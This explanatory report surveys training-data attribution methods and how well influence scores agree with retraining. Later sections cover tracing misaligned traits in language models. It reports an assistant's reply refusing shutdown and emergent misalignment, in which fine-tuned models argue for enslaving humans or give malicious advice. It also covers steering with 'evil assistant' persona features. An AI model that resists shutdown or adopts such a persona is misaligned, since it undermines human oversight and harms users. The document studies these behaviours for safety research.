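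### Limits of the math study

The sample covers only a small part of the pretraining data, so the models might depend on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues reply that the top documents are clearly relevant, that the correlations are strong, and that a model is unlikely to learn something as simple as small-number subtraction from rare texts. The last argument is convincing for arithmetic, because statements like 7 − 4 = 3 must be common on the web.

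The study leaves out the fine-tuning data. The researchers computed document gradients on the pretrained models but took the answers from fine-tuned versions, which follow instructions better. The fine-tuning examples may well include step-by-step solutions in the same format as the answers, and could account for some of the answers' wording.

The tasks are also few and simple, and the documents helped only within a task. For example, the researchers found no evidence that text about linear equations helps a model calculate slopes.

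Finally, they didn't remove the slope documents and repeat pretraining, so they haven't shown that those documents caused the slope answers. They did run a removal test on fine-tuning data, and its results support the scoring method. Another 7-billion-parameter model had 38% accuracy after they removed the 2,000 highest-scoring of 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, compared with 57% after random removal.

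### Removing the sentences behind a grammatical rule

Linguists have retrained small models to study indirect evidence. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes filtered corpus training, in which researchers delete every sentence with a certain construction and train a new model on the rest. The new models judged the missing constructions almost as well as models trained on the full corpus. They must have learned this from something else in the corpus, but the method doesn't show what.

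In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to look for such evidence. They trained models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and tested them on 15 grammatical phenomena from BLiMP, a benchmark of nearly identical sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

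Their query builds on the kind of contrast that Sindlinger and colleagues used. For a grammatical sentence $x^+$ and its ungrammatical partner $x^-$, the margin is the difference between their log-probabilities, and the query is a loss that falls as the margin grows:

$$m = \log p(x^+) - \log p(x^-), \qquad \ell = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}.$$

A pair with a margin of 0, where the model has no preference, has a weight of 0.5 in the gradient, while a pair with a margin of 4 has a weight of only 0.02. The trace therefore favors sentences that would help with the pairs the model is least certain about.

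For each phenomenon, Dai and colleagues did the following.

1. They scored all the training sentences with EK-FAC, including the attention layers, against up to 500 pairs.
2. They set aside the direct evidence, using hand-written rules that detect the construction.
3. They took the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus, as the indirect evidence.
4. They removed these sentences and trained a new model from the same initial parameters, with the rest of the data in the same order.
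5. They tested the new model on pairs that had played no part in the scoring.

They repeated this for five models that differed only in their initial parameters. For comparison, they trained models without 60,000 random sentences matched for length and word frequency, and without the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked as most similar to the pairs used for scoring. The table gives average accuracy for five of the phenomena, with the ungrammatical variant in brackets.

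| Phenomenon and example | Full corpus | Without random sentences | Without BM25's choices | Without indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural agreement: "This goose isn't [weren't] bothering Edward" | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 89.9% |
| Determiner and noun: "Craig explored that grocery store [stores]" | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Pronoun case: "Tara thinks that she [herself] sounded like Wayne" | 94.0% | 94.4% | 92.7% | 82.7% |
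| "Only" with "ever": "Only [Even] Bill would ever complain" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
| Reconstruction: "It's herself who Karen criticized [criticized Karen]" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |

Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences did, for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

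The largest drops are hard to interpret. Guessing would get half the pairs right, so the original models had hardly learned reconstruction. At 6.3% accuracy, the new models consistently prefer the wrong sentence, which looks more like a changed surface preference than a lost rule. On the seven phenomena where the original models scored above 85%, the median extra drop was 7.7 points, and the new models still scored at least 78%. The removed sentences therefore helped with rules that the models knew well, but the rest of the corpus still supported most of the ability.

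### Why retraining is better evidence than a ranking

With a ranking alone, a reader has to judge whether the documents are related to the query. The retraining test avoids that judgment by measuring how a model behaves when it has never seen the sentences. The matched random group rules out the possibility that removing any 60,000 sentences of that length would have done the same damage.

Removing the indirect evidence for one grammatical phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on the others by a median of 0.3 points, so the scores identified sentences that matter for a particular rule, not just for English grammar in general.

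The test shows that the 60,000 sentences matter as a group, but not which of them are responsible for the extra drop. In a smaller test on two phenomena, removing only the top 20,000 caused about 60% of the extra drop, so the higher-ranked sentences seem to matter more. Some of the damage may also be specific to certain sentence templates, because BLiMP generates the test pairs from the same templates as the pairs used to compute the scores.

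The results also don't show that indirect evidence is more important than direct evidence, because Dai and colleagues chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their high influence. In all five phenomena with enough direct evidence to compare, removing 60,000 direct examples did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. A fair comparison would remove the most influential sentences of both kinds.

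This sort of check takes a lot of compute even for tiny models. Training the 275 models took about 5,700 GPU-hours, while the tracing took 190 hours on less powerful GPUs. The results may also not carry over to larger models. Dai and colleagues cite Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry (2025), who found that training data tend to affect small and large models in correlated ways. But for the 36 prompts that Ruis and colleagues gave to both Command R models, the average correlation between the two models' influence scores was only 0.02. The larger model may have learned different things from the same text, which would fit the finding by Grosse and colleagues that traces become more abstract with scale. The scores may also be noisy.

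### Shared structure and shared words

Direct examples made up 34.1% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for one phenomenon and under 19% for each of the other fourteen. But they were much more common at the top of some rankings. For sentences such as "There aren't many lights darkening", direct examples made up 90% of the top 100 and 15% of the top 60,000. Someone who read only the top 100 would conclude that the model learned this construction almost entirely from direct examples.

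The indirect evidence shared few words with the pairs used for scoring. Its average BM25 score was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of the random group, and about half that of the sentences selected using BM25.

Dai and colleagues measured shared structure by breaking each hand-written rule into its structural conditions and counting how many a sentence meets. For example, one phenomenon pairs sentences such as "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves" with the same sentence ending in "herself". The rule for direct evidence requires a reflexive pronoun whose verb has a subject, and a relative clause inside that subject. "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" meets the first condition but has no relative clause. It still shows that the reflexive agrees with "several" and "personalities" rather than with the nearby name, "ESPN".

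The indirect evidence met these conditions at 1.3 to 62 times the rate of the random group, with a median of 4.7. These results cover only 11 of the 15 phenomena, because the measure hardly varies for the other four. The figures for words and for structure are on different scales, so they aren't directly comparable. The BM25 removals are better evidence that shared words matter little. Removing BM25's choices left accuracy within 2 points of the random group for 13 of the 15 phenomena.

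Some of the sentences counted as indirect evidence are actually direct. The rule for determiners and nouns only detects nouns on BLiMP's word list, which doesn't include "products", so "those products" was counted as indirect. Nobody has checked by hand how often this happens. But the three phenomena whose rules were deliberately limited to listed words had extra drops of 8.6, 3.2 and 5.8 points, all below the median, so this kind of misclassification can't explain the largest effects.

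### When related text is not enough

Oba and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion by adding sentences instead of removing them. They inserted sentences with invented words into 16 million words of Wikipedia text, up to 100 times each, and trained a small model on it. They tested whether the model had learned a property of the invented word, such as its gender or number. The inserted sentences gave evidence of that property at three levels of directness.

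| Evidence | Inserted sentence | Test pair |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "wug has devoted herself" | "wug has devoted herself [himself]" |
| Same structure, different words | "wug is painting herself" | The same |
| Different structure and words | "wug judges her work" | The same |

The model learned all seven tested phenomena from direct evidence, though at different speeds. For some phenomena, it failed to learn from sentences with the same structure but different words, even after many repetitions. Sentences with a different structure rarely helped.

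This seems to contradict the retraining results and filtered corpus training, but the experiments test different kinds of learning. In the grammar that Dai and colleagues studied, the model has already learned the words and has to learn a rule from tens of thousands of relevant sentences. In the wug experiment, the model can learn the rule for reflexives from the rest of Wikipedia, but it has to learn that wug is female from at most 100 repetitions of a sentence. There could be enough indirect evidence for a model to learn a rule, but too little for it to connect a new word to that rule.

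The models also differ in size, type and training data, and no one has run both tests on the same model, so this explanation is only plausible. Oba and colleagues limit their conclusion to small-scale settings, but their result is still a good reason not to treat a few related documents as proof that a model has learned something.

### Coverage of cases the corpus doesn't contain

Training data can prepare a model for situations that don't appear in it. The grammar experiments establish this for small models, and the slope traces suggest that it also happens in much larger ones. A list of the situations described in the training data would therefore leave out some that the data prepares a model for.

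Word search can miss indirect evidence. A search for the numbers in a slope problem wouldn't return the JavaScript function, and removing the sentences that BM25 found for the grammar tests made almost no difference. An auditor who searches a corpus for a situation and finds nothing can conclude only that the corpus lacks direct evidence.

Finding related text isn't enough either, because it may help only in some situations, and it can be hard to see which ones. The math documents helped with other problems of the same type but not with different types. We can group math problems by formula, but it is much less clear which situations are of the same type as a request to accept shutdown. They might be stories about machines, farewells between people, or instructions from an employer.

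Dai and colleagues compared the sets of 60,000 sentences behind different grammatical phenomena. Phenomena in the same linguistic category shared 11.7% of their sentences on average, and those in different categories shared 5.8%. Two random sets of that size would share about 2.5%. Grouping the phenomena by this overlap recovered three of the five categories that contain more than one phenomenon. An auditor could similarly trace a new situation alongside familiar ones to see which of them share documents. But the auditor might not have established categories to check the groups against, as grammar does, and even in grammar the method missed two of the five.

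## How far influence scores agree with retraining

Dai and colleagues could test their grammar traces by retraining because their models had only 67 million parameters. Nobody can repeat a large model's pretraining for every trace, so trust in a trace of something like the shutdown reply depends on how well influence scores predict the results of retraining in smaller experiments. Those results vary widely, and some of the disagreement comes from retraining itself.

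### Four ways to check a trace

The most direct check is leave-one-out retraining, in which the model is retrained without one document. Repeating this for many documents gives a correlation between the changes predicted by the scores and the actual changes.

Dai and colleagues removed a group of top-scoring documents, which makes the effect easier to see. This tests whether those documents matter as a group, but not whether they are ranked in the right order.

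The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the whole list of scores at once. A researcher draws random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data, each containing perhaps half of it, and trains a model on each one. If $\tau_i$ is the score of document $i$, the prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of its documents. The LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between these predictions and the actual values of the query:

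$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\; \big\{f(\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big),$$

where $\theta(S_j)$ are the parameters after training on $S_j$. An LDS of 1 means that the scores put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means that they give no information about the order.

The last check is whether the scores find documents already known to cause a behavior. A researcher can plant documents that state an invented fact, or filter out all natural documents with some property and confirm that a model trained without them lacks the behavior. Precision at ten is the share of the ten highest-scoring documents that belong to the known set. Bae and colleagues observe that researchers often use tests of this kind, such as finding deliberately corrupted examples, because the scores match retraining so poorly. This test is easier than matching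 retraining because a planted document only has to rank high, whatever the size of its score.

### Five gaps between a score and a retrained model

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared scores with retraining on networks of increasing size in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They began with Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, using networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between scores and retraining was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the correlation was also lower for deeper networks. Because the Hessian was exact, errors in approximating it can't explain these drops.

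Bae and colleagues later explained much of this by dividing the gap between retraining and influence scores into five parts. They start from a model retrained without one example and change one thing at a time until they reach the influence estimate.

| Gap | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start | Train again from the original random parameters | Continue training from the finished model |
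| Proximity | Let the parameters move freely | Penalize movement away from the finished model |
| Non-convergence | Keep lowering the loss on the training data | Keep predictions close to those of the finished model |
| Linearization | Solve the resulting problem exactly | Use a straight-line approximation |
| Solver | Invert the curvature matrix exactly | Approximate the inverse |

The first three changes turn retraining into the PBRF, the quantity that the damped formula estimates. Bae and colleagues don't count these as errors, because they change the question being answered. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes the warm-start gap similarly, comparing influence functions to fine-tuning near the final parameters rather than to retraining from scratch.

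Let $y_0$ be the outputs of the retrained model and $y_1, \dots, y_5$ the outputs after each change. The total difference can't exceed the sum of the five steps:

$$\lVert y_0 - y_5 \rVert \le \sum_{k=1}^{5} \lVert y_{k-1} - y_k \rVert.$$

Bae and colleagues measured each step by removing one random training example at a time, twenty times per network. For logistic regression, whose regularized loss has a single minimum, all five steps were small. For neural networks, the first three were much larger than the last two, usually by at least a factor of ten. In a two-layer transformer trained on a small collection of English text, non-convergence contributed most. Developers of large language models also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so non-convergence probably matters for those models too.

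The table shows how well influence scores ranked the effects of removing training examples, for networks that classify handwritten digits. It reports rank correlations because a trace is a ranking.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
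| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only twenty removals, a rank correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 is compatible with no relation. The results for retraining from scratch therefore show no sign of agreement, though weak agreement remains possible. The test is also harsh, because most random examples hardly affect the model, while a trace is mainly useful for its highest-scoring documents. However, the ranking for LeNet agreed only moderately even with the PBRF.

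Basu and colleagues found that scores were less accurate for wider and deeper networks. Bae and colleagues, however, found that width reduced the linearization error and that depth had no strong effect on any of the gaps. Both groups found that weight decay helps.

Bae and colleagues also found that the linearization error rises sharply and the warm-start gap grows as they remove more examples. Influence scores are therefore least reliable for estimating the effects of large removals. This is a problem for a coverage audit, which will often be about a whole category of text, such as every story about a machine and its off switch.

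### Retraining gives a different result each time

Two training runs on the same data end with different parameters, because developers usually start from random values and shuffle the data. Sindlinger and colleagues, citing Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), report that leave-one-out results are highly sensitive to this randomness. Basu and colleagues found that even the values they got by retraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, could be noisy and inaccurate.

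An invented example shows how serious this can be. Suppose that removing a document lowers the log-probability of a reply by 0.001, while changing the random seed moves it with a standard deviation of 0.02. If a researcher averages $n$ runs with the document and $n$ runs without it, the standard error of the difference is $0.02\sqrt{2/n}$. For the effect to be twice the standard error, the researcher needs

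$$n = 8\left(\frac{0.02}{0.001}\right)^2 = 3{,}200$$

runs of each kind. Removing a hundred such documents, with effects that add up to 0.1, would take one run of each kind. Group removals are therefore far more practical than leave-one-out tests.

Noise also limits the correlation that any method can reach. If 90% of the variance in the measured changes comes from the seed, even perfect scores would correlate with them at only about $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$ on average. A low correlation with single retraining runs is therefore weak evidence that the scores are wrong.

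To reduce noise in retraining, a researcher can average over seeds, as Dai and colleagues did with five models per condition, or hold the randomness fixed. In their tests of the dattri-LLM library, Liu and colleagues replayed the same training run without one sequence and measured the change in loss. Replaying the run removes nearly all the noise, but the result applies only to that run. The same document might have had a different effect if it had appeared at another point in training.

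### Scores add up, but documents overlap

Methods that score documents one at a time treat the effect of a group as the sum of its members' effects. This fails when documents can replace each other, for example when any one of three documents in the training data is enough for the model to show a behavior.

| Documents removed | Behavior present? | Actual change | Change predicted by adding leave-one-out effects |
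|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| A | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | No | −1 | 0 |

Each document has a leave-one-out effect of zero, so the sum predicts that removing all three would change nothing. In fact, the behavior disappears.

The problem also arises when the behavior isn't all or nothing. If each document independently has a 90% chance of teaching the behavior, $n$ documents teach it with probability $1 - 0.1^n$, which is 99.9% for three documents. Removing one of the three lowers the probability to 99%, a drop of 0.9 percentage points. Three such drops add up to 2.7 points, but removing all three documents lowers the probability by 99.9 points.

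Influence scores, which estimate the effect of a small change in weight, have the same weakness. If the behavior is already secure, slightly changing A's weight makes no difference, so A's score is close to zero.

The LDS would detect the failure. About one in eight random halves of a large corpus contains none of the three documents, and a model trained on such a half doesn't show the behavior. Scores of zero predict no difference between the subsets. If each document instead had a score of 1/3, the rank correlation between predicted and actual behavior would be about 0.61.

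That value of 1/3 is each document's Shapley value, which is its average contribution across every possible order of adding the documents. Only the first of the three to be added contributes anything, and each is first in a third of the orders. This divides the credit sensibly, but calculating it exactly requires training a separate model on every subset of the data, and even twenty documents have more than a million subsets.

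The effect of one document can also depend on another. If a behavior needs both documents A and B, removing either one eliminates it. Each document has a leave-one-out effect of −1, so adding their effects gives a predicted change of −2, but the actual change from removing both is −1.

The web text in a pretraining corpus is full of copies and paraphrases, so an auditor can't conclude from low individual scores that a kind of text is unimportant. It is safer to remove all text of that kind and retrain.

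### One model stands in for another

The standard formula uses only the parameters at the end of training. TracIn, an alternative, instead adds up what happened whenever the model trained on a document $z$. As Sindlinger and colleagues explain, its score for a query $q$ is

$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{t} \eta_t\, \nabla L(q, \theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z, \theta_t),$$

where the sum covers the steps at which the model trained on $z$, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. Each term estimates how much that step lowered the loss on the query.

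Suppose a model with one parameter trains on two documents, one early and one at the end, with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient of the query loss falls from 3 to 0.1 as the model learns the fact in question.

| Document | Gradient, early | Gradient, end | Term, early | Term, end | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the fact | 4 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.001 | 1.201 |
| Only loosely related | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.155 |

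At the final checkpoint, the loosely related document scores five times as high as the one that states the fact, but it contributed only about an eighth as much over the whole run. Chang and colleagues suspected a similar mismatch when an advertisement for a comics podcast ranked first in their trace for Cadillac and Detroit.

Researchers also sometimes trace a pretrained model instead of the fine-tuned one that showed the behavior, as Grosse and colleagues did for the shutdown reply. This can change the ranking because a score depends on which other continuations are likely. Before fine-tuning, the main alternative to the refusal may be ordinary narration, so text in which machines speak in the first person could score well. After fine-tuning, the model nearly always replies as an assistant and the main alternative is to agree, so text about machines that resist might rank higher than text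 in which machines simply talk.

Zhu and Cangelosi describe SOURCE, which uses several checkpoints, as more accurate for models trained in several stages. The multi-stage influence function tested on dolly-v2-3b is another attempt to handle multi-stage training.

### A test with known answers on GPT-2-type models

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether they could use influence scores to find the pretraining sentences responsible for a known property. They used four grammatical patterns and a benchmark of 7,731 facts, such as the capital of Poland. They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. For the facts, they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

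The procedure had four steps.

1. Find every training sentence with the target property, using a grammatical parser for the patterns and entity names for the facts.
2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another, from the same initial parameters, without those sentences.
3. Keep only the queries that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
4. Score a sample of about 5 million sentences against these queries and count how many of the top ten have the property.

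For each query, they ranked sentences by the difference between each sentence's influence on the correct version and its influence on the incorrect version. The last row of the table shows results for models trained on Wikipedia, and the other rows are for models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Precision is for the best of three methods: K-FAC, TrackStar and a plain comparison of gradients.

| Target property | Accuracy, full and filtered | Highest precision at ten | BM25 in comparison |
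|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few [all] cars" | 98.1% and 91.3% | 86% | Lower |
| "I'm not playing [I'm playing] anymore" | 86.0% and 54.0% | Up to 51% | Lower |
| "Which girls ran [ran girls]?" | 58.7% and 44.5% | Up to 51% | About equal |
| "The boy hurt himself [herself]" | 75.0% and 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% and 15.1% | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% and 17.3% | 26% | Lower |

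K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and the plain comparison of gradients was consistently weakest.

BM25 gets a perfect score because the two versions of the query differ only in the words "himself" and "herself". Subtracting one score from the other leaves a search for one of those words, and a sentence containing it almost always has the target property. Gradient methods also pick up sentences such as "the boy hurt his knee", which involve the same relation between a pronoun and its subject but count as misses. Precision on this pattern was much higher for the models trained on less text, which may have learned it less generally.

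Comparing two versions also made the task easier. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by their influence on the correct version alone, the results were similar for facts and for the patterns with "few" and "which", but clearly worse for "anymore" and "himself". An auditor tracing an open-ended reply has no ready-made incorrect version to subtract, so the figures in the table may be optimistic for that use.

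The results for facts are harder to interpret because the filtering barely worked. Sindlinger and colleagues considered only facts whose two entities appear together at least ten times in the corpus, which left 3,221 facts for Wikipedia. The filtered model missed 261 facts that the full model got right, but its accuracy was only 3.2 points lower, a net loss of about 103 facts. It must therefore have gotten around 160 facts right that the full model missed.

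They attribute these gains to the multiple-choice format. For example, if the filtered model has never seen "Warsaw", that city no longer competes with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained only one pair of models and shuffled the data separately for each, so chance could explain some of the gains and, if so, many of the losses too. If the filtered model lost a fact by chance, there are no responsible sentences for a trace to find, and low precision would not indicate a flaw in the method.

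### Errors or indirect evidence

The sentences that counted as misses were usually still related to the fact. For the Wikipedia model and K-FAC, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these fragments also contained a correct entity. Others expressed the right relation with the wrong entity, such as naming the capital of Germany for a query about France.

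Some of these sentences look like errors. Sindlinger and colleagues rescaled every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short sentence a large share of the total. They think this explains the fragments.

Other misses probably did help the model. Every mention of Paris makes "Paris" a more likely word, and so a more likely answer to any question about a capital. A model can get a fact right partly because the answer is common. This is a real effect of the training data, though it isn't how we'd like a model to know something.

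The scoring rule was also stricter than the filter. For entities with fewer than 30,000 mentions, Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences that mention only one of the two entities from the filtered model's training data. The precision test counted those same sentences as misses, so the 66% includes some of the text whose removal was meant to make the model forget the fact.

This design can't show how many misses are errors. The filtered model failed even though most of the non-target sentences were still in its training data, so those sentences weren't enough alone. They might still have been necessary, or have made the target sentences more effective. To test this, a researcher would have to keep the target sentences, remove the high-scoring misses, and retrain. Nobody has done this for facts in this setting, but Dai and colleagues did it for grammar by removing only indirect evidence,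 and accuracy fell.

These figures are therefore best read as a measure of how often the top of a trace contains direct evidence, and are a poor measure of how often it is wrong. Either way, most of the top ten documents for a fact won't state it, and the reader will have to work out what those documents contributed.

### The case against scores on language models, and the replies

Li and colleagues (2025) tested influence functions on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found poor results in most settings. They blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the definition of influence itself, because a change in a model's parameters doesn't always produce a corresponding change in its behavior. They prefer to compare the model's internal states for a training example with those for a query.

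The complaint about the definition is the most serious, because better computation wouldn't resolve it. The definition does account for outputs, since the formula converts the change in parameters into a change in the query. But the query is usually the log-probability of one particular wording, which can rise without the model refusing more often.

One possible remedy is to approximate the Hessian better. K-FAC did better than plain gradient comparison in the grammar tests, which supports this approach, as does the work of Hong and colleagues on approximation errors. But the gains diminish. In a smaller test by Sindlinger and colleagues, the eigenvalue correction that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC raised average precision by less than half a percentage point. A better approximation also reduces only the solver error, which Bae and colleagues found to be among the smallest of the five gaps.

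SOURCE and MAGIC address the warm-start and non-convergence gaps directly by following the training run instead of looking only at its end. In the GPT-2 fine-tuning test by Quirke and colleagues, MAGIC's scores had a rank correlation of 0.98 with retraining, far higher than SOURCE's or EK-FAC's.

Liu and colleagues got a somewhat lower figure for MAGIC, an average rank correlation of 0.833, when they trained GPT-2 further on 512 short sequences and replayed the run without one sequence at a time. AdamW-influence, a method in their own library that also accounts for the internal state of the training algorithm, reached 0.845 in less time. Both results show that gradient methods can predict the effect of a single sequence on a language model. However, the run had only sixteen updates, from one pass in batches of 32, and the replay kept everything else fixed. Pretraining involves vastly more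 updates, and small errors can grow with each one.

These methods also become impractical with many queries, which is why Sindlinger and colleagues left them out. MAGIC starts from the gradient of one query at the end of training and carries it backward through every update, so each new query needs another backward pass through the whole run. For OLMo-2-32B, a hundred queries would take a thousand GPUs at least seven years. SOURCE needs less computation, but it repeats the gradient and curvature calculations for several parts of the run.

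### Whether different methods name the same documents

If methods with different weaknesses picked out the same documents, that would be some reassurance even without retraining. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods of four types, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from another model, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on five datasets and compared the methods' scores for 1,000 random documents in each case.

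Different types of methods produced rankings that agreed little, and the rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. Even methods of the same type often produced only moderately similar rankings. These patterns were broadly stable across models and datasets, so they probably don't result from one unusual setup.

Another test used one method's scores to predict which of two documents a different method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same type. Across types, it exceeded 65% only between word-based and embedding methods.

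Schoenegger and Roth conclude that two methods can produce different overall rankings and still agree about which of two documents matters more. The mathematics makes this reading doubtful. Kendall's $\tau$, a standard rank correlation, is the share of pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The pair test fits a separate weight for each query, and that weight can be negative, so a perfectly reversed ranking counts as perfectly predictable. Ignoring ties and sampling error, the accuracy for a query is therefore

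$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1 + |\tau|}{2}.$$

A pair accuracy of 75% means $\tau$ is either 0.5 or −0.5. For plain gradient methods and Hessian-based influence functions, Schoenegger and Roth report high pair accuracy but negligible average correlation. This would happen if one method roughly reversed the other's ranking on some queries and matched it on the rest. An auditor would then need to know which queries are reversed before substituting one method for the other.

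Small differences in implementation can also change influence scores. Sindlinger and colleagues compared several ways of making K-FAC and EK-FAC computationally feasible. Using K-FAC instead of EK-FAC hardly changed the scores, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97. But batching queries with low-rank approximations, as Grosse and colleagues did, gave scores that correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from compressed gradients. The comparison covers just sixteen query pairs per pattern, and precision at ten was at most 6 points below that of the best alternative. So two versions of the same method may find similar kinds of sentences but rank different ones first.

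Schoenegger and Roth did no retraining, so their results show how far the methods agree but not how accurate they are. Two methods could agree because the same prompt template affects both, or disagree because each captures part of the truth. The second possibility is why Schoenegger and Roth suggest combining methods of different types. Their results still rule out treating the trace from any one method as the list of responsible documents.

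### What a published trace should include

The most useful addition to a trace is a removal test. It should compare the effect of removing the top documents with the effects of removing random documents of similar length and the top BM25 results, using several seeds. If the model is too large to retrain, researchers can test a smaller one, but the result may not carry over because traces change with model size. Without any removal test, the scores support only the claim that giving these documents extra weight is estimated to make the reply more likely, not that the reply came from them.

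Readers should also expect a control with a known answer, run with the same software, corpus sample and settings. For example, if a fact was planted in several training documents and only three of them appear in the method's top ten, readers know roughly how much to trust its other lists.

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several influence methods and report the one that supports the conclusion they want. An honest researcher could do the same by accident, for instance by adjusting the damping until the documents make sense. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the method and settings before reading any documents, then reporting which documents stay near the top under a different method, damping value or training seed.

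The claim that documents about a subject had no effect on a model's behavior needs the strongest support. Each document can score low because the corpus covers the subject many times over, as in the example with three interchangeable documents. Only retraining without the whole group can distinguish this redundancy from a lack of effect.

The shutdown trace meets some of these standards, since Grosse and colleagues printed the full top ten and tested the method on famous quotations. But they didn't retrain a language model without the science fiction. The trace therefore makes stories about lifelike machines a good candidate for a removal experiment, but it doesn't show whether the assistant would have agreed to be shut down if it hadn't been trained on them.

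## Tracing misaligned traits and testing the documents found

In 2026 several groups published experiments that removed training data to test its effect on misaligned traits. Most deleted fine-tuning examples, because fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, but one group changed the pretraining text.

### Emergent misalignment and persona features

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code. The models also began arguing for enslaving humans and giving malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Other groups have since produced it by fine-tuning models on subtly harmful medical, legal or financial advice. Harmless versions of this data don't have a comparable effect.

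A few thousand samples of bad code contain nothing about who should rule the world, so a model fine-tuned on them must get its views on that subject from somewhere else. The leading explanation is that the model learned to imitate many characters in pretraining, including some villains. Bad advice is easier to predict if the speaker is malicious, so fine-tuning on it strengthens a malicious character, and the model then answers questions about other subjects as that character too.

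Some of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a model's activations by adding together a few directions, called features, from a very large set. Researchers work out what each feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the first feature tied to emergent misalignment, a "toxic persona" in GPT-4o, and could control the misalignment by strengthening or weakening that feature.

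If such a feature exists before the bad fine-tuning, the fine-tuning probably amplified a trait the model already had. That trait likely came from pretraining. But the models in these studies are assistants that had already been through instruction and safety training, and a feature that responds to attempts to break a model's safety rules could have formed during that training.

### From persona features to web documents

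In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used six steps to look for the kind of text behind these features.

1. They fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or computer security. They trained another copy of each model on good advice from the same field.
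2. They gave both copies the same 44 prompts and measured the average activation $Z_i$ of each feature $i$. The difference $\Delta_i = Z_i^{\text{bad}} - Z_i^{\text{good}}$ cancels out changes that any training on, say, medicine would cause.
3. They ranked the features by this difference and picked about 30 per model by hand, favoring descriptions that mentioned manipulation, mockery or attempts to bypass safety rules.
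4. They steered the well-behaved copies with each feature, adding a multiple of its direction $d_i$ to the activations, $h' = h + \alpha d_i$, and checked whether the model became misaligned.
5. They ranked one million web documents by how strongly each document activated the features that had passed this test.
6. They fine-tuned three of the models on top-ranked documents, to see whether the documents themselves would cause misalignment.

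To measure misalignment, GPT-4o-mini graded answers to eight open-ended questions. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so that gibberish wouldn't count.

Steering with about a fifth of the hand-picked features caused misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the answers coherent. Features picked at random from the same ranking almost never had this effect. The strongest hand-picked feature, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Steering with it made 62% of the answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Steering in the opposite direction with some of the features lowered the rates of misaligned answers from misaligned models to close to 1%. These features therefore have a causal effect on the behavior.

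The web documents came from an open corpus and were spread evenly over 24 topics. Many of the top-ranked ones were fan-site descriptions of fictional villains. Others dealt with domination and coercive control, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes who present harm as self-defense. The top-ranked texts for sarcasm features covered many subjects and shared only a mocking tone.

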